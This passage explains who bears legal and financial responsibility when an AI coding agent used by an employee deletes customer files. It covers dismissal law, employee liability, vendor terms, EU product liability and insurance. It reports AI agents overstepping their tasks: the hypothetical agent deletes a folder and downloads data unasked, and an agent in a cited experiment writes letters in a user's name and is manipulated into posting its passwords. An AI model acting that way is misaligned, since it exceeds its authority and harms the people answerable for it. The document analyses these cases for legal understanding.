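Dismissal must also be within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer. A code of practice from Acas, the public body for workplace disputes, sets out the basic procedure. The employer should tell Dana in writing what it accuses her of, hear her side at a meeting where she can bring a companion, and offer an appeal. If the employer unreasonably ignores the code, the tribunal can increase her compensation by up to 25%.

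The tribunal decides whether Dana's employer had good reason to think she downloaded the price lists, not whether she actually did. The portal's record of activity on her account would be a weak reason if the employer knew an agent had been using her login. A reasonable investigation would also check the agent's transcript and the laptop's process records.

The employer also has to choose its accusation carefully. Litigated's *EE Loses Unfair Dismissal Appeal Over 'Fraud' Claim Against Long-Serving Employee* (2026) describes how the phone company EE dismissed a customer adviser with 16 years of unblemished service over four incidents it treated as fraud. A tribunal found no reasonable basis for calling any of them fraud, but still upheld the dismissal because one was a serious breach of policy. The Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned that decision. An employer would therefore take a risk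 by dismissing Dana for stealing price lists if it could show only that she left an agent unattended.

The employer also should not punish Dana mainly for denying the accusation, because she may have nothing to admit if the agent acted without her knowledge. Machins' *Employee Unfairly Dismissed for Refusing to Admit Wrongdoing, Tribunal Finds* describes the case of a man who denied vaping at work. The tribunal accepted that his employer genuinely believed he had done it and had investigated properly, but found dismissal too harsh.

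If the employer uses a chatbot to assess the evidence, Dana may ask to see the prompts. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that a tribunal could then compare the prompt and the answer with the evidence the employer relied on. A prompt such as "write a letter explaining why Dana is guilty" would suggest the employer had already made up its mind.

Most American employees have much less protection. Under at-will employment, an employer can dismiss someone for any legal reason or none. Illegal reasons include discrimination and retaliation for reporting certain violations. A contract or union agreement may require good cause, and Montana requires it by statute after a probationary period. Elsewhere, a company could usually dismiss Dana even if it didn't know whether she or the agent had made the download. The evidence could still affect her unemployment benefits, because states generally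 deny these for misconduct but not for an ordinary mistake.

### What makes discipline fair

Under UK law, the outcome would depend mostly on whether the employer had approved the agent, what its policy required and what the logs show:

| Situation | Likely result for Dana |
|---|---|
| Approved agent, policy allowed unattended work, logs show the agent chose the deletion | No misconduct, so at most more training |
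| Approved agent, policy required her to review deletions, she switched the review off | A warning, or dismissal if she knew the danger and the harm was serious |
| Agent she knew was banned, logs show it chose the deletion | Discipline for using it, and dismissal may be fair |
| Any agent, logs show only her account | Weak grounds for accusing her of a deliberate act, but possibly enough for breaking a rule on using agents |

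In the last case, better logs could help either side.

A Beijing court considered a similar case. In July 2024, Ms Wu, a lawyer at an insurance company, uploaded a table of problems found in company audits to an outside AI platform for help with slides and data analysis. The company dismissed her a month later for a serious breach of its rules, pointing out that she had signed a confidentiality agreement and attended security training.

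The court ordered the company to continue her employment and pay her lost wages and bonuses. The judge, Chai Xu, explained the decision to China Youth Daily (胡, 2026, *员工用AI辅助办公被辞退*). No company rule clearly banned outside AI tools, and the company had given no training on them. Its own rules required intent for a violation, and she had only wanted to do her job better. The company also couldn't prove that the table was core confidential information or that the upload had caused any harm. According to the radio station 中国之声's *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), a manager had recommended the tool to her.

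The judgment is final, but it applies Chinese law, and Ms Wu chose to upload the file herself. Dana's employer could prove real harm, because the customer files are gone, but would find it harder to prove that Dana chose to delete them.

Canadian lawyer Vanessa Lapointe takes a similar position. In Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026), she argues that employers should treat AI as an ordinary work tool. Discipline is appropriate if an employee ignores a policy or passes on a false answer without checking it. It is harder to justify if the employee was trained, followed the policy and checked the result, but a mistake still got through.

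Public reports of dismissals often give too little detail to judge. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage, describes a developer who was fired after AI-generated code broke a live system. The company had strongly encouraged the use of AI coding tools and provided too little oversight. The summary names neither party, so nobody can check whether the developer had skipped a required test. Illingworth (2026) wrote in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that no employer had yet been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool.

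### Policies that make staff answerable

Managers in a Wharton study found it unclear who should be responsible when AI fails, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*. A written policy can settle this in advance, but many policies assume that a person will see the result before it has any effect. The table compares a city government's rules for its staff with those of two open-source projects, many of whose contributors write code as part of their jobs:

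| Policy | What a person must do | Would it cover Dana's case? |
|---|---|---|
| City of Boston's 2023 guidelines on generative AI | Check AI-generated content and remain responsible for the outcomes of the tool | Poorly, because the agent deleted the folder before she could check anything |
| Linux kernel's rules on AI coding assistants | Review the code, sign it off personally and take full responsibility for it | It would cover the repair but not the deletion |
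| LLVM's policy on AI tools (LLVM develops software for building programs) | Review and answer for the contribution, and approve what agents do in the project's online spaces | Best of the three, but only for actions in those spaces |

Boston's guidelines compare AI to autocorrect, whose mistakes remain the writer's responsibility. That makes sense for a letter, which the writer can read before sending. But an employee can't review an agent's delete command before it runs unless the harness pauses for approval. If Dana's employer wants her to answer for deletions, it should require approval for them and configure the harness to request it. A rule that staff are "responsible for all AI output" would give her no practical way to prevent the loss.

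### Unapproved agents and agents from home

Suppose Dana had installed the agent without asking anyone. Her employer would have a much stronger case for disciplining her if she had known of a clear ban, and a weaker one if her manager had seen the agent on her screen for months and praised her speed. The Beijing case suggests that an employer can't easily encourage the use of a tool and later treat it as misconduct.

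An agent that an employee brings from home creates further problems. The venture investor Tunguz imagines a graduate who has trained a personal agent throughout university and brings it to the first day of work. He compares this with the first iPhones in offices, but notes that a rogue phone couldn't sign contracts. He thinks the company is liable for the contracts such an agent signs and the code it deploys.

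That may be right for claims by outsiders, but it doesn't settle how responsibility is divided between the employer and the graduate. The employer chooses an approved agent's product, default settings and access, whereas the graduate makes most of those choices for a personal agent and so bears more responsibility for what it does. The transcripts would probably also be in a personal account that the employer can't search. If the graduate refused to share them, the employer might be unable to find the cause, and the graduate would lose the best evidence that the agent had acted unasked.

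An employer that allows personal agents should agree with employees beforehand on access to the agents' logs, and give each agent its own limited credential, as it would for an approved one.

### Claims by the employer for its loss

Suppose recreating the customer files costs the employer €60,000 and it asks Dana to pay. Dana's liability differs widely between England, California and Germany.

#### England

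In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who was a colleague. The employer was vicariously liable, and its insurer paid the father's compensation. The insurer then sued the driver in the employer's name and won. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the driver had broken a duty in his employment contract to use reasonable care.

English law therefore lets an employer claim its whole loss from a careless employee, even for an ordinary mistake. But employers rarely do this, for several reasons:

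- Most employees couldn't pay, and a lawsuit would alarm their colleagues.
- After *Lister*, insurers agreed among themselves not to pursue employees unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. The agreement isn't law, but it removed the claimants most likely to sue.
- An employer that was also at fault may recover only part of its loss. In 1952, the Court of Appeal refused to let a hospital board shift the whole loss onto an inexperienced doctor.
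- The employer can't simply take the money from Dana's wages. It needs a legal basis, such as a term in her contract or written consent that she gave before the incident.

If Dana used the agent as her employer expected, she probably wasn't careless, and *Lister* wouldn't apply.

#### California

Section 2802 of the California Labor Code, by contrast, requires an employer to reimburse employees for necessary expenses and losses that result directly from doing their jobs or following the employer's directions, and employees can't waive this right. If the supplier sued Dana over a download that her agent made while repairing the test, she could ask her employer to pay her legal costs and any damages. The employer might reply that the download had nothing to do with her job. She would answer that using the agent was her job, even if the download was not part of the task.

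The section doesn't protect every employee. Section 2865 makes an employee liable to the employer for a "culpable degree of negligence", so an employer could still sue someone who had been seriously careless. The state's wage rules are stricter about deductions from pay, allowing them for breakage or lost equipment only if the employee was dishonest, acted wilfully or was grossly negligent.

#### Germany

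German courts have developed a scale that ties what an employee pays to how serious her fault was. According to the employment-law journal Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht (2024), she pays nothing for the slightest negligence and usually a share of the loss for ordinary negligence. For gross negligence she normally pays all of it, though courts often reduce the amount, and for intent she pays everything. The scale covers any work done for the business.

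The law firm MTH Partner's *Labour law* explains that employees' liability is limited because even careful people make mistakes and the employer decides on their equipment and working conditions. Dropping a company phone is an example of slight negligence, while operating machinery drunk is gross negligence.

The table applies this scale to three employees who each earn €5,000 a month before tax and whose agents each cause the same uninsured loss of €60,000:

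| What the employee did | Likely grade | Starting point | Plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used an approved agent as instructed | Slight negligence at most | €0 | €0 |
| Used an approved agent but skipped a required check | Ordinary negligence | A share of €60,000 | €5,000 to €15,000 |
| Gave an unapproved agent credentials for live systems | Gross negligence | €60,000 | About €18,000 to €25,000, but possibly all of it |

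Courts have no fixed formula for ordinary negligence. They consider the employee's record, the size of the loss compared with her pay, and whether the company had clear safety rules. An equal split would cost her €30,000, or six months' pay. The result in the table is lower because, according to the journal, awards often fall between one and three months' gross pay.

The estimate for gross negligence is based on two cases reported in the journal. In 2024, a court ordered an employee earning €4,600 a month to pay €20,000 of a €67,570 loss, or about 30%. In an earlier case, a professional driver who had been drunk paid €7,010 of €16,718, or about 42%. The same percentages of €60,000 are roughly €18,000 and €25,000. Two cases are only enough for a rough range, and the Federal Labour Court has refused to set a fixed upper limit.

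The court's best-known reduction concerns a cleaner who earned €320 a month. To silence an alarm from an MRI scanner, she lifted a plastic cover and pressed a large red button marked "magnet stop". The repair cost €30,843. The court treated her mistake as very serious but limited what she had to pay to a year's wages. Like an agent that deletes a folder to clear an error, she made a small problem much worse while trying to help. Unlike the cleaner, who pressed the button herself, Dana never saw the delete command.

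Gross negligence fits the third employee in the table better than intent. She knowingly broke a rule by giving the agent the credentials, but she did not mean to lose the files, and a Federal Labour Court ruling published by Haufe requires the fault to cover the damage as well as the breach. The same ruling confirms that poor organisation can count as the employer's own fault if it helped cause the loss. If the employer had kept its only backup where the same credentials could delete it, a court might assign the employer a quarter of the blame. The starting point would then fall from €60,000 to €45,000, before any further reduction.

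The employer has to prove that the employee broke a duty and that she was at fault. If it can't show from its logs whether she skipped a required check, it may recover nothing. The employee has to prove any fault by the employer, which may require logs only the employer has.

Contracts can reduce the claim further. The collective agreement for municipal employees limits their liability to intent and gross negligence, so the second employee would owe nothing if she worked for a city. Many employment contracts also set short time limits for making claims. In ArbG Regensburg's *Auslegung einer vertraglichen Ausschlussfristenregelung* (2022), a packaging company sought €588,317.88, more than four years' pay, from a department head after a subordinate attached the wrong file to an application for lower electricity charges. The company argued that she was grossly negligent in leaving such an important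 task to a subordinate.

An employer could say the same of an employee who left an important task to an agent. But the court never decided whether the delegation in that case was negligent, because the contract required written claims within three months and the company had waited about three years.

### Claims by outsiders against the employee

An outsider can sue the employee instead of the employer, because in all three places people are generally liable for their own wrongs, even those committed at work. The supplier or a customer would have to prove that Dana herself was at fault, for example because she knew the agent had deleted files before and still let it work in the folder unsupervised. A claim for breach of the portal's terms would normally be against her employer, which is the party to the contract.

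Outsiders will usually sue the employer instead, unless it is insolvent or they want to put pressure on Dana personally.

The German scale does not protect an employee from outsiders' claims, because it applies only between employer and employee. Suppose a customer wins €60,000 from the employee who skipped a required check, and the employee's share under the scale is €10,000. She owes the customer the full €60,000, but can demand that her employer cover the other €50,000. If the employer is bankrupt, she may have to bear the whole loss herself. An employee in California would have a similar problem, since the right to reimbursement is worth little if the employer has no money.

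### How far users should answer for their agents

One argument for holding users fully answerable is that they choose when to delegate and can check the result. They may also become careless if they think they can pass responsibility to software. Matthew Kropp of the consulting firm BCG told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process". In *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) describe a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the AI was presented as an employee rather than a tool, the managers found 18% fewer errors, and the accountability they assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points.

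The result supports giving people a clear duty to check, but it also suggests that the employer bears some responsibility. Companies decide whether to put an agent on the organisation chart, and that choice apparently affects how carefully people review its work. The errors in the study were ones that managers could look for, whereas Dana would have had to notice a command while it was running.

Users also can't predict every step. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which mathematician Hannah Fry asked an agent to report a pothole. It did, but it also wrote to her member of Parliament and signed the letter with her name. Later, Fry's team told it not to share anything sensitive with someone called "George". Fry, posing as George, then persuaded it to reveal its passwords, which it also posted on a public website. Her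 team was trying to provoke mistakes, so the experiment can't show how often this happens at work, but it does show that an agent may disclose sensitive information even when clearly told not to.

The employer also gains most from the time an agent saves. If an agent saves 100 engineers five hours each a week, and their time is worth €50 an hour, the company gains €1.15 million over a 46-week working year. A €60,000 loss is about 5% of that gain, but a full year's pay for an engineer earning €5,000 a month. A rule that made one engineer pay for the loss while the company kept the savings would be hard to justify.

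Still, an employee who never faces consequences has less reason to follow the rules. The German scale handles this better than *Lister* because it separates the choices an employee controls from the agent's steps that she can't foresee. She pays nothing if she uses the agent as instructed, but skipping a required check can cost her months of pay. In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, cited by Canadian HR Reporter, 43% felt that they took the blame when AI went wrong. Some may have deserved the blame, but an employer that wants its staff to check every deletion also has to give them time to do so.

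## What vendors and insurers take on

Once Dana's employer has paid its customers, it will ask the vendor that supplied the agent and its own insurers to share the loss, since Dana can usually cover little of it. Suppose the deletion cost $200,000, of which $60,000 was spent to recreate the company's own records and $140,000 to compensate customers.

### Responsibility and caps in vendors' contracts

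The standard contracts make the customer responsible for an agent's actions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers are responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf, and must set clear instructions and limits and review the agent's actions. The terms for the Business Edition of Google's *Gemini Enterprise* make the customer "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and for everything they do. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no separate clause on agents, but they make the customer responsible for all activity under its account, which has much the same effect. If Dana had used a personal account, Anthropic's consumer terms would make Dana herself responsible.

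The contracts also limit what the vendor pays if it is at fault:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Most the vendor pays | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The same |
| When the cap doesn't apply | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct |
| Losses excluded | Indirect losses, including lost profits and lost data | Indirect losses, including lost profits, with some exceptions |
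| Outsiders' claims the vendor takes over | Intellectual property only | Intellectual property only |
| Promise about performance | None | The service will broadly match its documentation |

The OpenAI column uses the May 2025 version of the company's services agreement. A newer version has applied since January 2026, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists the same exceptions to the cap for it.

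An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. These indemnities would help if a rival claimed that the agent's code infringed its copyright, but not if a customer sought compensation for deleted files. The promise about documentation could be more useful. If OpenAI documented that a sandbox blocked access to other folders and the sandbox failed to do so, the employer would have a claim for breach of contract.

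Liability caps are lower for beta and preview features. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for these to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less, and Google Cloud's *Service terms* cap it at $25,000. An employer should therefore check whether an agent is still labelled beta or preview before connecting it to live systems.

The contracts give customers few rights to the records they would need for a claim. Administrators of OpenAI's enterprise product "may be able to" see logs of what staff did. Anthropic's commercial terms include no right to logs, although the company may keep the inputs and outputs of certain models even where it had agreed not to retain a customer's data, so it may hold a transcript that the employer has lost. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI normally deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, so an employer that wants to keep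 the transcripts would need to export them before cancelling.

### A loss larger than a year's fees

Suppose the employer pays $24,000 a year for the agent and proves that the vendor was at fault for the whole $200,000. What it can recover depends on the contract:

| Situation | Most the employer recovers | Left with the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ordinary cap applies | $24,000 | $176,000 |
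| The agent was an Anthropic beta feature | $1,000 | $199,000 |
| All of the loss counts as lost data or another excluded loss | $0 | $200,000 |
| OpenAI's terms apply, and the employer proves gross negligence | $200,000 | $0 |

The third row could realistically apply under Anthropic's terms, which explicitly exclude lost data. Anthropic could also argue that compensation paid to customers is an indirect loss. The last row requires proof of an extreme lack of care, and releasing a model that sometimes goes beyond its task would probably not be enough.

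Courts don't enforce every cap. Anthropic's terms choose California law for customers outside Europe, and in 2025 the California Supreme Court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. That exception doesn't cover an accidental deletion. Both vendors also send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so there will probably be few public rulings on these clauses.

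### When a vendor is liable outside the contract

The customers and the supplier never agreed to the vendor's terms, so the cap doesn't bind them. In the United States, they could sue the vendor for negligence or for selling a defective product, and California's section 1714.46 would stop the vendor, too, from blaming the AI's autonomy. But US courts disagree about whether software is a product, and many don't allow such claims for purely financial loss.

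The employer might also end up paying for a successful claim against Anthropic. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims "related to" the customer's inputs, and the cap doesn't apply to this duty. If the owner of a deleted file sued Anthropic, Anthropic could argue that Dana's request was such an input. The employer would reply that the claim concerned the model's behaviour. The duty doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law, but a badly chosen delete command isn't obviously either.

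*Mobley v. Workday* opened another way to sue a vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and was rejected each time. He sued Workday, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it was not his employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. US discrimination laws count an employer's agents as employers. In May 2025, the judge allowed the age claim to continue as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 or over could ask to join. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminated, which Workday denies.

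This theory treats Workday, a company, as the legal agent, so it doesn't require treating software as a person. Under it, a vendor might be liable alongside an employer whose AI agent screens applicants. The theory would do little for the owners of the deleted files, because they would need a similar law that extends the employer's duties to its agents, and nobody had delegated the handling of their files to the vendor.

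### The EU's new rules on defective products

In the EU, people harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) extends this rule to software. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) lists AI systems and software that runs as an online service among the products the directive covers. Open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and the new rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date.

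An agent sold earlier could still come under the new rules if the vendor later changes it substantially. The text published by the Council of the EU (2024) treats a substantially modified product as essentially a new one. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates or increases a danger. Replacing the model with one that goes beyond its task more often might qualify, but a routine update would not.

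Only natural persons can suffer damage that counts, and the directive covers only some of their losses:

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's own business records | No | The employer is a company, and it used the data professionally |
| A self-employed customer's invoices | No | The customer is a natural person, but the data is professional |
| A private customer's family photos | Probably | The customer didn't use them professionally, although the employer stored them as part of its business |
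| An employee's own laptop, used for work and at home | Yes, if the agent damages it | The directive excludes only property used *exclusively* for work |
| The supplier's weaker bargaining position | No | The supplier is a company, and this type of loss isn't on the list |

The employer therefore can't use the directive to recover the $60,000 it spent on its own records, even if the agent was defective. It can rely only on its contract and ordinary national law. The European Commission also proposed a directive on fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

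A private customer would have a much better position than the employer. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, taking into account its instructions and its foreseeable use. The customer would have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several steps:

1. If the customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
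2. If the vendor doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It also does so if the agent broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
3. If the agent was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
4. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the customer only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

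The vendor can rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. This defence would be hard to use for overstepping in general, because researchers have published tests for it.

If the agent was defective because it was too easy to manipulate, planted instructions wouldn't reduce the vendor's liability either. The directive gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness. The vendor also can't limit by contract what it owes the injured person. If the model and the harness come from different companies and the model is defective, the customer can claim the full amount from either company.

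### Who could have prevented the loss

Vendors have a reasonable argument for making the customer responsible. The customer chooses the task, the account and the folders the agent can reach, and the vendor can't know which folder holds the only copy of something valuable. A vendor that charges $24,000 a year also hasn't set that price to cover a $200,000 loss.

Customers can argue that only the vendor can change how the model behaves. In Lim and Neo's tests, one model sometimes broke a written rule that two others always followed, even though writing the rule was all the customer could be expected to do. Customers also can't fully control which version they get. OpenAI's 2025 agreement lets the company update its services periodically and requires notice only if an update materially reduces their functionality. An update could make a model more likely to overstep without reducing its functionality,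 so OpenAI might not have to notify customers.

The vendors' argument is stronger when the employer left the agent with access it didn't need, as with the deleted folder, than when an agent breaks a clear limit the customer has set. The standard terms don't distinguish between these cases, but cloud contracts show that they could. AWS's customer agreement makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts "except to the extent caused by our breach". That exception protects customers only where the vendor has made a commitment that it can breach.

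Vendors could also include some cover in the price. If one of a vendor's 500 customers lost $200,000 each year, covering that loss would cost $400 per customer, or less than 2% of a $24,000 annual fee. But one faulty update could affect all 500 customers at once. If each lost $200,000, compensating them would cost $100 million, more than eight times the $12 million they pay in annual fees. Insurers also worry about many customers having losses at the same time.

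### How ordinary insurance treats an authorised agent

Most business policies were written for hackers, careless professionals and physical accidents. An agent that deletes files with a valid login is none of these:

| Policy | What it usually covers | The deleted folder |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The company's own costs and outside claims after a security failure, and sometimes after other system failures | Covered only if the wording includes accidents by authorised users or software |
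| Professional liability | Claims that the company did its paid work carelessly | May cover the customers' $140,000, if storing the files was part of that work, but not the employer's own $60,000 |
| General liability | Injury and damage to physical property | Probably nothing, because the standard US form doesn't count electronic data as physical property |

Cyber policies usually cover losses from unauthorised access or malicious code. The employer authorised the agent, so it needs wider wording, often called "system failure" or "operational error" cover. If the agent deleted data because an attacker had planted the instruction, the loss would fit the usual wording better. Whether the insurer pays can therefore depend on the cause. The employer normally has to prove that the policy covers its loss, so its claim could fail if the agent's transcript is missing.

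Policies also commonly exclude harm that the insured person intended. If the agent chose to delete the folder, nobody at the company intended the harm, so this exclusion shouldn't apply. If Dana had deleted it out of spite, the insurer could refuse to cover her, though many policies still protect an employer whose senior managers weren't involved.

If both policies were worded to cover the losses and each had a $25,000 deductible, professional liability insurance would pay $115,000 and cyber insurance $35,000, leaving the employer with $50,000. If both policies excluded AI, the employer would bear the full $200,000, less anything it recovered from the vendor.

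An insurer that pays can usually take over the employer's claim against the vendor, but the contract's liability cap still applies. The EU directive also lets an insurer take over an injured person's claim. For example, an insurer that compensated a private customer for lost family photos could pursue the vendor without the cap.

### AI exclusions and dedicated AI policies

Verisk, which publishes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and a third is for policies that cover a company's products and completed work. The definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text or code, so the exclusions probably apply to coding agents. They would change little for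 Dana's employer, because general liability insurance rarely pays for lost data anyway. They would matter more to a company whose agent switched off a cold store and ruined the goods inside.

The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies. It applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, by anyone. This could remove cover for the customers' $140,000 even if the main mistake was an administrator's decision about permissions. An employer should check for such wording when it renews a policy, since a one-sentence exclusion could matter more than the policy's coverage limit.

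Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. In April 2025, Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. If an agent overstepped in 2% of tasks when the insurer assessed it and still does so in 2%, its performance hasn't fallen, so the policy might not pay even if one of those tasks destroys a customer folder. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also started in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard and audits, and has advertised cover of up to $50 million.

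Audits give the insurer a reason to demand separate accounts, backups and usable logs before it sets a price. But these policies are too new to have a long record of paid claims, and a high coverage limit is of little use if the policy excludes the agent's most likely mistakes.
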